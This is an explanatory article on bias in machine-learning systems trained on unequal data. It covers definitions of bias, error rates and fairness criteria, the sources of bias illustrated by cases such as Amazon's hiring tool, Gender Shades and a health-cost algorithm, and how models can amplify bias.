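# Bias in AI systems trained on data from an unequal world, and which bias trade-offs organisations should accept

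## What does "bias" mean when a machine learns from data?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Banks use it to predict who will repay a loan, employers use it to sort job applications, and courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Language models, which produce text, and image models, which produce pictures, also use machine learning. All of these systems learn from records produced by societies that have treated, measured and described groups of people unequally. The resulting problems are usually called "algorithmic bias".

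Concern about unfair predictions is older than today's AI systems. Psychometricians have studied since the 1960s whether educational tests predict performance fairly, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The paper also calls "biased" an overloaded word, and much of the confusion in public arguments comes from people using it to mean different things. The easiest way to start separating those meanings is to look at how a machine learns from data.

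### How a model learns from examples

Suppose a lender wants to predict repayment. For each past borrower, it has facts that it knew when it made the loan, such as income, occupation and credit history, which are called features. It also has a record of the outcome, called the label, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if they defaulted. A learning algorithm takes thousands of these pairs of features and labels and searches for a rule that turns features into scores, usually between 0 and 1, that are close to the labels. Least squares, an old and simple method, picks the rule that minimises the sum of (score − label)² over all the examples. The lender then sets a threshold, say 0.7, and accepts new applicants who score above it.

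The ideal score is a kind of lookup table, in the description that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) give in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. For every combination of features, it holds the share of people with that combination who have the outcome. A diabetes score built on height and weight would give, for people 1.76 metres tall who weigh 68 kilograms, the share of them who have diabetes. In symbols, with X for the features and Y for the label, the ideal score is

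r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

No real dataset fills the whole table, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. So algorithms approximate the table from the cases they have.

This procedure does not distinguish between patterns the lender would defend in public and patterns it would not. It selects patterns only by whether they bring scores closer to labels. Models therefore reproduce unfair patterns to the extent that those patterns are predictive, as Mitchell and colleagues put it.

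Deleting the column for sex or race does not prevent this. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One visit reveals almost nothing about a person, but a whole browsing history contains many such weak signals, which together identify gender fairly accurately. A model that relied on the sex column will tend to reconstruct sex from the other columns once that column is deleted. They also imagine a start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA encodes ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in the United States, so the model ends up using ancestry even though nobody at the start-up asked for a model of it.

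### Bias as departure from a standard

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London use "bias" in an old, neutral sense to mean "deviation from a standard". The standard can be statistical (the true figure for a population), moral, legal or of some other kind, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

Danks and London point out that women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both are biased by that statistical standard. Whether either is morally biased depends on how the gap arose and on what the distribution of jobs ought to be. Danks and London acknowledge that a history of discrimination against women makes the aerospace figure more suspicious, but the percentage alone is not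 enough to show that women were wronged.

A self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh may match Pittsburgh driving perfectly and still be biased relative to driving across the United States. Cases are harder when two standards conflict. Suppose the law forbids a lender to use a characteristic that helps predict repayment. The lender's model will depart from the legal standard if it uses the characteristic and from the statistical standard if it doesn't. Similarly, a developer who thinks the present allocation of healthcare is unjust might deliberately train an allocation system on data that depict the allocation people ought to have, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. In both cases, "unbiased" has no definite meaning until somebody names the standard, which is why Danks and London call the bare accusation of bias "uninformative".

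Other definitions include a particular standard. The International Organization for Standardization defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others, which makes equal treatment the standard. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) cites that definition but adds that some biases are useful, such as autocorrect's preference for "the" over "teh".

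A definition by standards leaves open where a bias comes from. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a division by origin in 1996, and both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still cite it:

- **Pre-existing bias** has its roots in social institutions, practices and attitudes. A lender's records carry it if employers in the area have long paid one group less.
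- **Technical bias** arises from technical constraints. A booking screen with room for ten flights favours whichever airlines the sorting rule puts on top.
- **Emergent bias** arises in use. Danks and London's car would show it if its owner shipped it from America to Britain, where people drive on the left.

Engineers can often remove a technical constraint, and a buyer can stop using a system in settings it does not suit. Pre-existing bias is harder to deal with, partly because the term covers two different complaints about data.

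### Inaccurate data, and accurate data about an unjust world

People who call training data biased may mean either that the data describe the world inaccurately or that they accurately describe an unjust world. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, separates these complaints by asking whether the injustice affects the accuracy of the data.

If an employer trains a hiring model on performance reviews in which managers rate women below men who do equally good work, the labels are wrong and the model will also underrate women. Lending has a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that some credit histories count only loans from formal banks, which understates how reliably people repay in immigrant communities where informal lending is common. More accurate records would help in both cases.

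Hellman imagines a job applicant, Aliyah, who went to a school that the state unjustly underfunded. She lacks skills that employers look for, and a skills test records this accurately, so there is no error to fix. A better test would only measure the effect of the bad school more precisely. Hellman concludes that more accurate data will not reduce this kind of unfairness.

Mitchell and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment. Police arrest records are a poor measure of crime because they reflect where police look as well as who offends. If someone could measure crime perfectly, this statistical problem would disappear, but crime rates would still reflect social arrangements, including decisions about what counts as a crime. Arrest data have both problems, which is probably common.

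Someone who cares only about accuracy can reply that Aliyah's case involves no bias. On Danks and London's definition, that reply is half right, because the data meet the statistical standard. Whether a rejection based on them departs from a moral standard depends on what employers owe to people whom others have wronged. Reasonable people disagree about that, and collecting more data won't settle it. Hellman expects inaccuracy to fade as data collection improves, which would leave accurate but unjust cases as the larger part of the problem. That seems likelier in lending, where banks see every missed payment on the loans they make, than in policing, where nobody counts the offences that go undetected.

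### Counting a model's errors

To claim that a system treats groups differently, we need a way of counting. Suppose 100 people apply for a loan. Sixty would repay and 40 would default, so the base rate of repayment (the share of applicants who would repay) is 60%. The model accepts 50 applicants, called "positives", and rejects the other 50.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
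| Accepted | 45 true positives (TP) | 5 false positives (FP) | 50 |
| Rejected | 15 false negatives (FN) | 35 true negatives (TN) | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Four measures come straight out of these numbers.

| Measure | What it answers | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Of those who would default, what share does the model accept? | FP / (FP + TN) | 5/40 = 12.5% |
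| False negative rate | Of those who would repay, what share does the model reject? | FN / (FN + TP) | 15/60 = 25% |
| Precision | Of those the model accepts, what share would repay? | TP / (TP + FP) | 45/50 = 90% |
| Selection rate | Of all applicants, what share does the model accept? | (TP + FP) / all | 50/100 = 50% |

Most of the mistakes come from using the wrong denominator. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gets the false positive rate wrong, dividing the false positives by everyone the model predicts to have the trait. In this example that gives 5/50, or 10%, which is the share of acceptances that turn out badly.

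The word "positive" can also confuse readers. In lending, a false negative harms the applicant, who receives an undeserved refusal. In a system that flags people as likely criminals, a false positive harms the innocent person. Before comparing figures, it helps to check which outcome each paper has labelled positive.

In practice, a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can calculate precision and the selection rate without knowing this, but it can only estimate the two error rates, because both depend on what those applicants would have done.

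### Comparing groups

To check whether the model treats groups alike, an auditor draws up a separate table for each protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic that discrimination law covers, such as race, sex, age or disability. The auditor then picks a quantity that should match across the tables. Researchers have proposed dozens of these quantities, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce them to essentially three. In the formulas below, Ŷ is the decision (1 for accept), Y is the true outcome (1 for repay), R is the score, and a and b are any two groups.

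**Statistical parity** requires the same selection rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

The formula leaves out Y. This is an advantage if the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy, or if the difference in outcomes results from injustice, but it is also a weakness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Statistical parity holds, but the carelessly chosen recruits do worse on average, and their group gets a bad track record through no fault of its own.

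**Equalised odds** requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b).

The lender above would satisfy this measure if the figures were 12.5% and 25% for every group. Mitchell and colleagues associate it with the point of view of the people the model assesses. Someone who would repay wants the same chance of a loan as anyone else who would. The measure relies on Y being accurate, so if biased managers supplied the labels, equal error rates against those labels are worth little.

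**Calibration** requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r.

In the stricter and more common version, that probability also equals r, so in every group, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 repay. This describes all applicants with that score taken together and guarantees nothing about any one of them. Equal precision is a closely related criterion for yes-or-no decisions. Calibration suits the point of view of the decision-maker, who has to act on a score before the outcome is known.

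Calibration also tends to result from ordinary training, provided that the model can detect group membership from the features. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model, with no fairness adjustment, to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both men and women. A company that advertises its calibrated scores may therefore be reporting little more than that the training worked. It cannot simply add equalised odds either, because the two criteria are incompatible except in trivial cases, as Benger and Ligett note in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*.

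All these comparisons become unreliable when groups are small. If only eight people in a group would default, accepting one more of them moves the false positive rate by 12.5 percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues for this reason that auditors should run statistical tests instead of comparing a single figure with a fixed cut-off. The problem is worst for combinations of characteristics, such as older women of one ethnic minority, because each added characteristic makes the group smaller.

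### Who sets the standard

Danks and London accept that sometimes no technical, psychological or social remedy will fully remove a bias. The people responsible must then choose "the least bad" among systems with different biases, which requires a value judgement.

In practice, people often make that judgement without saying so. If a lender loses as much by refusing someone who would have repaid as by lending to someone who defaults, it minimises its total losses by setting the threshold at a score of 1/2. If it loses far more on a default than it gains on a good loan, it will set a higher threshold. It then lends to fewer people who would default but refuses more who would have repaid, and its calculation leaves out the harm to the people it wrongly refuses. Standard model evaluations also treat every wrongful refusal as equally harmful. Mitchell and colleagues object that being refused money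 for an education is very different from being refused money for a holiday home.

Kasy (2024) takes this complaint further in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, arguing that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, so that "bias" means a departure from maximum profit. Kasy would instead ask how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare, both between groups and within them. The criticism does not apply to statistical parity, which does not depend on profit, but it has some force against measures that start from the decision-maker's view of the score. In either case, choosing a measure favours some people's interests over others'. If some bias remains whatever an organisation does, who decides which bias to accept, and on what grounds?

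## How does an unequal world get into the training data?

An organisation choosing between biases needs to know where each one came from, because a remedy that works for one can do nothing for another. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two colleagues. One has built a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's because its training data includes too few women. She collects photographs of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. The other has trained a model on people's ratings of job candidates, and it rarely scores women as suitable. He copies her fix and collects many more rated women, but nothing changes, because the ratings are a poor measure of ability and the new records contain the same kind of rating.

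Suresh and Guttag describe the making of a dataset as a series of steps. Sampling determines which people enter the dataset. One measuring step turns the facts a developer would like to know about each person into recorded features, and another turns the outcome that matters into a label. The algorithm then fits a rule to the features and labels of the people in the sample. Collecting more data changes only the sampling. That was enough for the smile detector, but not for the hiring model, whose fault lay in how outcomes were turned into labels.

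The framework lists six sources of harm. Historical bias, representation bias and measurement bias enter with the data, and aggregation bias enters when a developer fits one model to everybody. Evaluation bias comes from testing a model on unsuitable data. Deployment bias comes from using a model for a purpose its developers did not design it for, as when a judge sets the length of a sentence with help from a tool designed to predict reoffending. One system can have several of these biases at once.

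### Historical bias

Hellman's job applicant, Aliyah, was a case of historical bias, the framework's term for inequality that appears in accurate data. Image search results for "CEO" are another example. In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, so results showing 5% women would have been accurate. Google nevertheless changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Suresh and Guttag think the people affected should have a say in such decisions.

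The best-known case in hiring is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on interviews with five people familiar with the project. Amazon's engineers began work in 2014 on the tool, which rated candidates from one to five stars. They built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms. The models learned from résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

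By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its models were not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants listed, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". This makes sense because a skill that everybody lists cannot distinguish one candidate from another, so the models relied on wording, which differed between men and women. Amazon neutralised the terms it had found but had no guarantee that the models would not sort people by others. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

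The case is less clear than its reputation suggests. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they looked at its recommendations. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so sex bias was not the only reason to drop it. Dastin does not specify what the models were trying to predict. If they scored candidates on their similarity to past applicants, the male dominance of the industry is enough to explain the result. If they predicted whom managers had hired, the labels may also have reflected the managers' own prejudices. Either way, another ten years of résumés from the same industry would probably have produced much the same models.

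### Representation bias

Representation bias arises when a group is too rare or too atypical in the data for the model to work well on it. Training minimises the error over all the examples, so a group that supplies 5% of them has little effect on the model, and the algorithm has few cases to learn the group's distinctive features from. Suresh and Guttag point out that this can happen even when the sample mirrors the population exactly. A developer may therefore need to collect more than a proportionate share of data from a minority.

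Many samples don't mirror the population. Smartphone apps collect less data from older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled images widely used to train image classifiers. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A classifier trained on it was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in images from Pakistan or India than in those from North America and Western Europe.

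A study of face analysis made the problem famous. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Its test set was balanced by gender and skin type, using a scale that dermatologists use. No system got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, as MIT News reported at the time. For women with the darkest skin, two of the systems were wrong more than 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

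Evaluation bias helps explain how such systems reached the market. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience, while darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% respectively. If a system misclassified 34.7% of a group that supplied 4.4% of the test images, those errors would lower its overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which a buyer comparing products might not notice.

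Buolamwini and Gebru measured the systems' outputs, not their training data, so the cause is an inference. Suresh and Guttag think the likely cause is under-representation in the training data. The figures also describe how well products from 2018 guessed gender, which is a different task from recognising who somebody is.

The best evidence on face recognition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests algorithms submitted by developers. In 2019 NIST published results for nearly 200 algorithms, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. It reported that most of the algorithms performed differently across demographic groups.

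A recognition algorithm computes a similarity score for two photographs and declares a match if the score reaches its threshold. A false negative is a missed match, and a false positive is a match between two different people. False negatives depend heavily on picture quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. They increase when nobody has adjusted the camera for very tall or short people, or when bad lighting under-exposes dark skin, a problem that more training data will not fix. False positives, however, vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and one possible reason is that some groups are under-represented in the training images.

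The gaps in false positives are still large, even though overall accuracy is high. In *Face Recognition*, a talk at a technical meeting in June, Grother (2026) showed results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. With the same threshold for everybody, it wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. Grother also said that a recent leading algorithm will find anyone in the database if the photographs are good enough and not too old, with caveats that include demographics.

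Searching a large database can produce wider gaps. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test on a gallery of about 350,000 people. NIST measures false positives by searching the gallery for people who are not in it, so any match is a mistake. In the examples given, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for East European women. With one algorithm, the rates for all groups were within a factor of three.

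Part of this reflects who is in the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. People have more chances of a false match when more people who resemble them are on file, but that accounts for a factor of three to four, far short of 200. The gallery holds only 10,675 West African women, so the imbalance lowers their chances of a false match, and the gap per comparison is probably wider than 19.

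Large gaps do not seem inevitable, given how much the algorithms differ. Grother also notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, as one would expect if training data matter. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken face match.

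### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Suresh and Guttag treat it as a form of what they call measurement bias, where features or labels mismeasure what they are supposed to represent. With enough data, purely random errors average out and do little lasting harm, but errors that differ between groups remain. Doctors are more likely to miss a condition in women when the diagnosis depends on how patients describe their pain, so diagnosis records understate how many women have it. If a factory monitors one group of workers more closely, it will record more mistakes by that group, which may then lead it to monitor them more closely still.

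Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined how one such error in a label affected patients. American health systems run programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so many health systems use commercial software to identify the patients who will benefit most. The product in the study used a year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. At the hospital where the team worked, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider whether patients above the 55th should join.

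The researchers compared predicted need with actual health, using scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Their conditions also tended to be more severe, with higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes.

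Yet the software predicted cost, as its developer had trained it to do. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score was roughly calibrated for cost, and an audit that used cost as the true outcome would have found little wrong. But cost depends on how much care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, so the score underestimated how ill they were compared with White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, Black patients may have less trust in the health system, and doctors may treat them differently.

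To estimate how much this mattered, the team simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then changed the label, using the same hospital's data to train one model to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the health model. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained the software to predict a combination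 of health and cost, without adding any Black patients to the training data, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

There were sensible reasons to use cost as the label. Claims record it for every insured patient, and the organisations that pay for care have good reason to predict it. The better label, the number of diagnosed chronic conditions, is also a proxy, because a condition is recorded only when somebody diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. If Black patients receive less care, this count probably understates their illness too, and the real gap may have been wider than the study could measure.

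### Selective labels

A lender sees repayment only from the people it lent to, so its earlier decisions determine whose outcomes its records contain. Such records are said to have selective labels. They lack the evidence that could show a past refusal was wrong, however prejudiced it was. Suppose a lender has had 1,000 applicants, and its loan officers refused everyone who had no credit history with a bank. Its records can't show how many of those people would have repaid.

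| | Applicants | Would repay | Past decision | Outcomes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a bank credit history | 700 | 630 (90%) | Accepted | 630 repaid, 70 defaulted |
| Without one | 300 | 255 (85%) | Refused | None |

Suppose also that lending is profitable as long as at least 80% of borrowers repay, so the lender ought to accept both groups. But it has no repayment outcomes for the second group, so a model trained on its records has no sound basis for scoring them, and the lender cautiously keeps refusing them. When it checks the new system against its records, the false negative rate is 0/630, or 0%. The true rate is 255/(630 + 255), or 29%. If the 300 are mostly immigrants who have borrowed informally, that error falls mostly on them.

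Making a few exceptions can mislead the lender in the opposite direction. Suppose the officers had lent to 40 of the 300, all people they knew personally, and 39 had repaid. The records would show a repayment rate of 97.5% for people without a credit history, well above the true 85%. Because the officers chose these borrowers using knowledge they didn't record, the model would overrate the rest of the group.

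The lender could learn the true rate by lending to a random sample of these applicants, but not by handling more applications under the old policy. If it lent to 60 of the original 300, it would expect 51 to repay and nine to default, and it would have to accept the losses on those nine loans.

Court records have a similar gap, because a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) partly addresses this by using differences in how often judges release defendants. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, because the records show whether they returned. An algorithm selects more of these people to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The paper then compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear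 with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. The method works only if judges receive similar mixes of cases, and it cannot assess defendants whom even lenient judges jail.

### Proxy features

Neutralising the word "women's" was not enough for Amazon's engineers to trust the ratings, because other words also carried some information about gender. Such words are proxy features, which are inputs that carry information about group membership without naming it. Postcodes are proxies for race wherever people of different races live in different neighbourhoods.

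Such weak signals add up quickly, as they do in a browsing history. Suppose a word is 1.2 times as common on men's résumés as on women's. Seeing it once barely changes the odds that the writer is a man. But if a résumé contains 20 such words, and each is independent evidence, the odds go from even to 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1. Words in real résumés are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but Amazon's models could use 50,000 terms.

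Some proxies are invisible to people. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which clinical experts cannot do. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen member of a racial group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99.

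The researchers largely failed to find an explanation. Body-mass index predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases with 0.61, so neither could account for the result. The models still worked on cropped and noisy images.

This shows that information about race is available, but not that diagnostic models use it. A model trained to detect pneumonia will learn to use race only if race helps to predict the pneumonia labels in its data. That will be true wherever doctors have diagnosed some groups less reliably than others. Hospitals can't remove race from an X-ray by deleting a column, because the image doesn't store it separately.

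Proxy features are also awkward because many of them are useful. Years of continuous employment may be evidence of a candidate's experience, but they also correlate with sex because women take more career breaks. An employer that removes everything correlated with sex will lose some information it has good reason to want.

### Aggregation bias

Aggregation bias arises when a developer fits one model to groups in which the same feature means different things. The ideal score P(Y = 1 | X = x) then differs between groups, but the model gives only one score for each x. Suresh and Guttag's example is HbA1c, a blood test that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Studies suggest that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women, and the complications of diabetes also vary by ethnicity. A single model for predicting complications is therefore unlikely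 to be the best for any group, even if the training data represents every group equally.

Suppose the same test reading means a 30% risk of complications in one group and a 50% risk in another. A model that cannot tell the groups apart, trained on equal numbers of patients with that reading from each, will predict a 40% risk for all of them, which is wrong for both groups. If 90% of the patients come from the first group, the model will predict 32%. That is nearly right for the majority but far too low for the minority, who may then miss treatment.

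Ten times as many patients in the same proportions would still produce 32%. The model needs as input either the patient's group or a measurement that captures whatever causes the difference. Such a measurement would be better where it exists, because ethnic categories are a crude guide to biology. Suresh and Guttag point out that leaving group membership out of a model does nothing about aggregation bias, so a hospital may have good reason to keep a group membership column that an employer would want to delete.

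| Source | What it distorts | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Nothing in the record, which accurately describes an unequal world | No. Better data describe the inequality more precisely |
| Representation bias | Accuracy for groups that are rare or atypical in the data | Yes, if the new data come from those groups |
| Proxy labels | The outcome that the model learns to predict | Not more of the same label. A different label can help |
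| Selective labels | Which people have a recorded outcome | Only if the data include people like those whom past decision-makers refused |
| Proxy features | Whether a model is really blind to group membership | No. Extra columns usually make membership easier to infer |
| Aggregation bias | What a feature means for members of each group | Only if the data identify the group or measure the cause of the difference |

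## Can a model become more biased than its data?

Historical bias and proxy labels would harm people even if a model copied its training data perfectly. But models can also amplify bias, which means that the difference between groups is larger in their predictions than in their training data. Bias amplification is measured against the training data, so a model with none can still be badly biased by other standards.

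A model can amplify the bias in its data when it turns uncertain evidence into a single answer, or when training favours large groups. Once a system is in use, its outputs can also change the data that later versions learn from.

### Best guesses

Suppose the cook is a woman in 67% of a dataset's cooking pictures, and a model has to say whether the cook in a new picture is a man or a woman. If nothing in the picture helps, the model maximises its accuracy by always answering "woman". It is then right 67% of the time, but it labels every cook a woman. It could match the data by answering "woman" for a random 67% of the pictures, but it would then be right only 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time.

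The model's scores may be perfectly calibrated. Each of these pictures would get a score of 0.67 for "woman", in line with the data. The threshold of 0.5 amplifies the bias by turning every 0.67 into a "yes".

The idea comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity and the people taking part. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in the training data, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. The share of women rose from 67% to 84%. It did not reach 100% because most real pictures contain some clues to the cook's gender. A model that guessed "woman" only when it had no clue would produce the 84% figure if about half the pictures gave none.

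Averaged over 212 activities, the predictions shifted by 5 percentage points towards whichever gender was already more common, although fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The shift was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender's share was above 70%. The average shift was about 4 points on MS-COCO, a second collection, where the model predicted objects and the gender of the people near them. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to keep each gender ratio close to the one in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on MS-COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy.

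Part of the original result came from a badly chosen threshold. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) reports that the MS-COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. Resetting the threshold to give the right overall share cut the measured amplification from 4 points to 0.1, a better result than the original correction achieved.

Wang and Russakovsky also showed that the original measure did not separate errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender. The model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men, but it labelled too many of the people near keyboards as men. On the original measure, it therefore seemed to associate men with keyboards. Using a measure that separates these errors, they found that objects biased the gender predictions by 0.027, while gender had almost no effect on the object predictions. When they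 masked the people in the pictures, the effect of objects on gender predictions rose to 0.049. The best-guess explanation predicts this rise, because the model can then use only the surroundings.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) examines when models amplify bias, using artificial groups whose bias the researchers could control. They sorted images of objects into two classes and inverted more of the images in one class than in the other, so that inversion represented group membership. The models amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. The effect was strongest early in training, when a model had learned to recognise the group but not yet the class. When the researchers swapped the roles of group and class, models reduced the bias early in training instead. Medium-sized models amplified bias least.

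The finding comes from simple image tasks with two classes and two groups. If it carries over to hiring, a model could become more biased than its data, because gender is probably easier to infer from a résumé than ability is.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) reports that a standard training method also adds to bias by systematically giving too much weight to features that only slightly predict the outcome. Removing the overweighted features reduced bias without harming accuracy.

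*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies the idea to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It argues that any model trained to maximise accuracy on a biased outcome, such as rearrest, will be more biased than its data. The worry is reasonable, but the claim does not hold for every model. Hall and colleagues found conditions in which models dampened bias, and Wang and Russakovsky moved a threshold and removed nearly all of the amplification they had measured.

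Comparisons between a model and its data can also mislead. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion, a publicly released image generator, with its training data for 62 occupations. The model appeared to amplify gender imbalances by 12.57 percentage points. But the prompts never mentioned gender, whereas many training captions did, especially when the person's gender was unusual for the job. For example, captions specified the gender of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Limiting the comparison to training images whose captions resembled the prompts and omitted gender reduced the measured amplification to 4.35 points.

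The settings a company chooses after training also affect bias. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) changed only the number of steps in a later version of Stable Diffusion, and the share of generated lawyers who fitted the gender stereotype varied between 94.9% and 98.7%. In smaller models trained on data with a known bias, some settings amplified the bias and others reduced it.

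### The pull of the majority

Training usually minimises a model's average error, which can fall even when the model gets worse on a small group. Suppose one group supplies 95% of the examples and another 5%. A change that lowers the majority's error rate by 1 percentage point and raises the minority's by 10 still reduces the average error, because 0.95 × 1 is more than 0.05 × 10. Training will tend to produce such changes when the model has limited capacity.

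*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of students' work, shows how these errors turn into amplification. In any group, the share of students to whom a model gives a high mark equals the share who deserve one, plus the false positives, minus the false negatives. Suppose the model makes the following errors, all as percentages of the group:

| | Deserve a high mark | False positives | False negatives | Receive a high mark |
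|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English speakers | 60% | 8% | 4% | 64% |
| English learners | 40% | 3% | 9% | 34% |

The gap between the groups is 20 points in the data and 30 points in the model's predictions. *BRIDGE the Gap* predicts this pattern of errors when the training data includes few English learners, because the model is then more likely to miss their good answers.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* that a model can amplify bias even when the groups in its data are the same size. They compare a single model for two groups with a separate model for each, and define amplification as a larger gap in error between the groups under the single model. They also show that making the model larger does not always close the gap. Stopping training early sometimes helps. The theory covers a simplified kind of neural network,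 and they tested it on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

Companies often shrink a trained model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning deletes some of its weights (the numbers that training sets), and quantisation stores them less precisely. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested both on a model that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Deleting 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but errors did not rise evenly:

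| | Before pruning | After pruning | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.5% |
| False positive rate, women | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6.3% |
| False negative rate, men | 62.65% | 67.9% | 8.4% |
| False negative rate, women | 19.09% | 26.8% | 40.3% |

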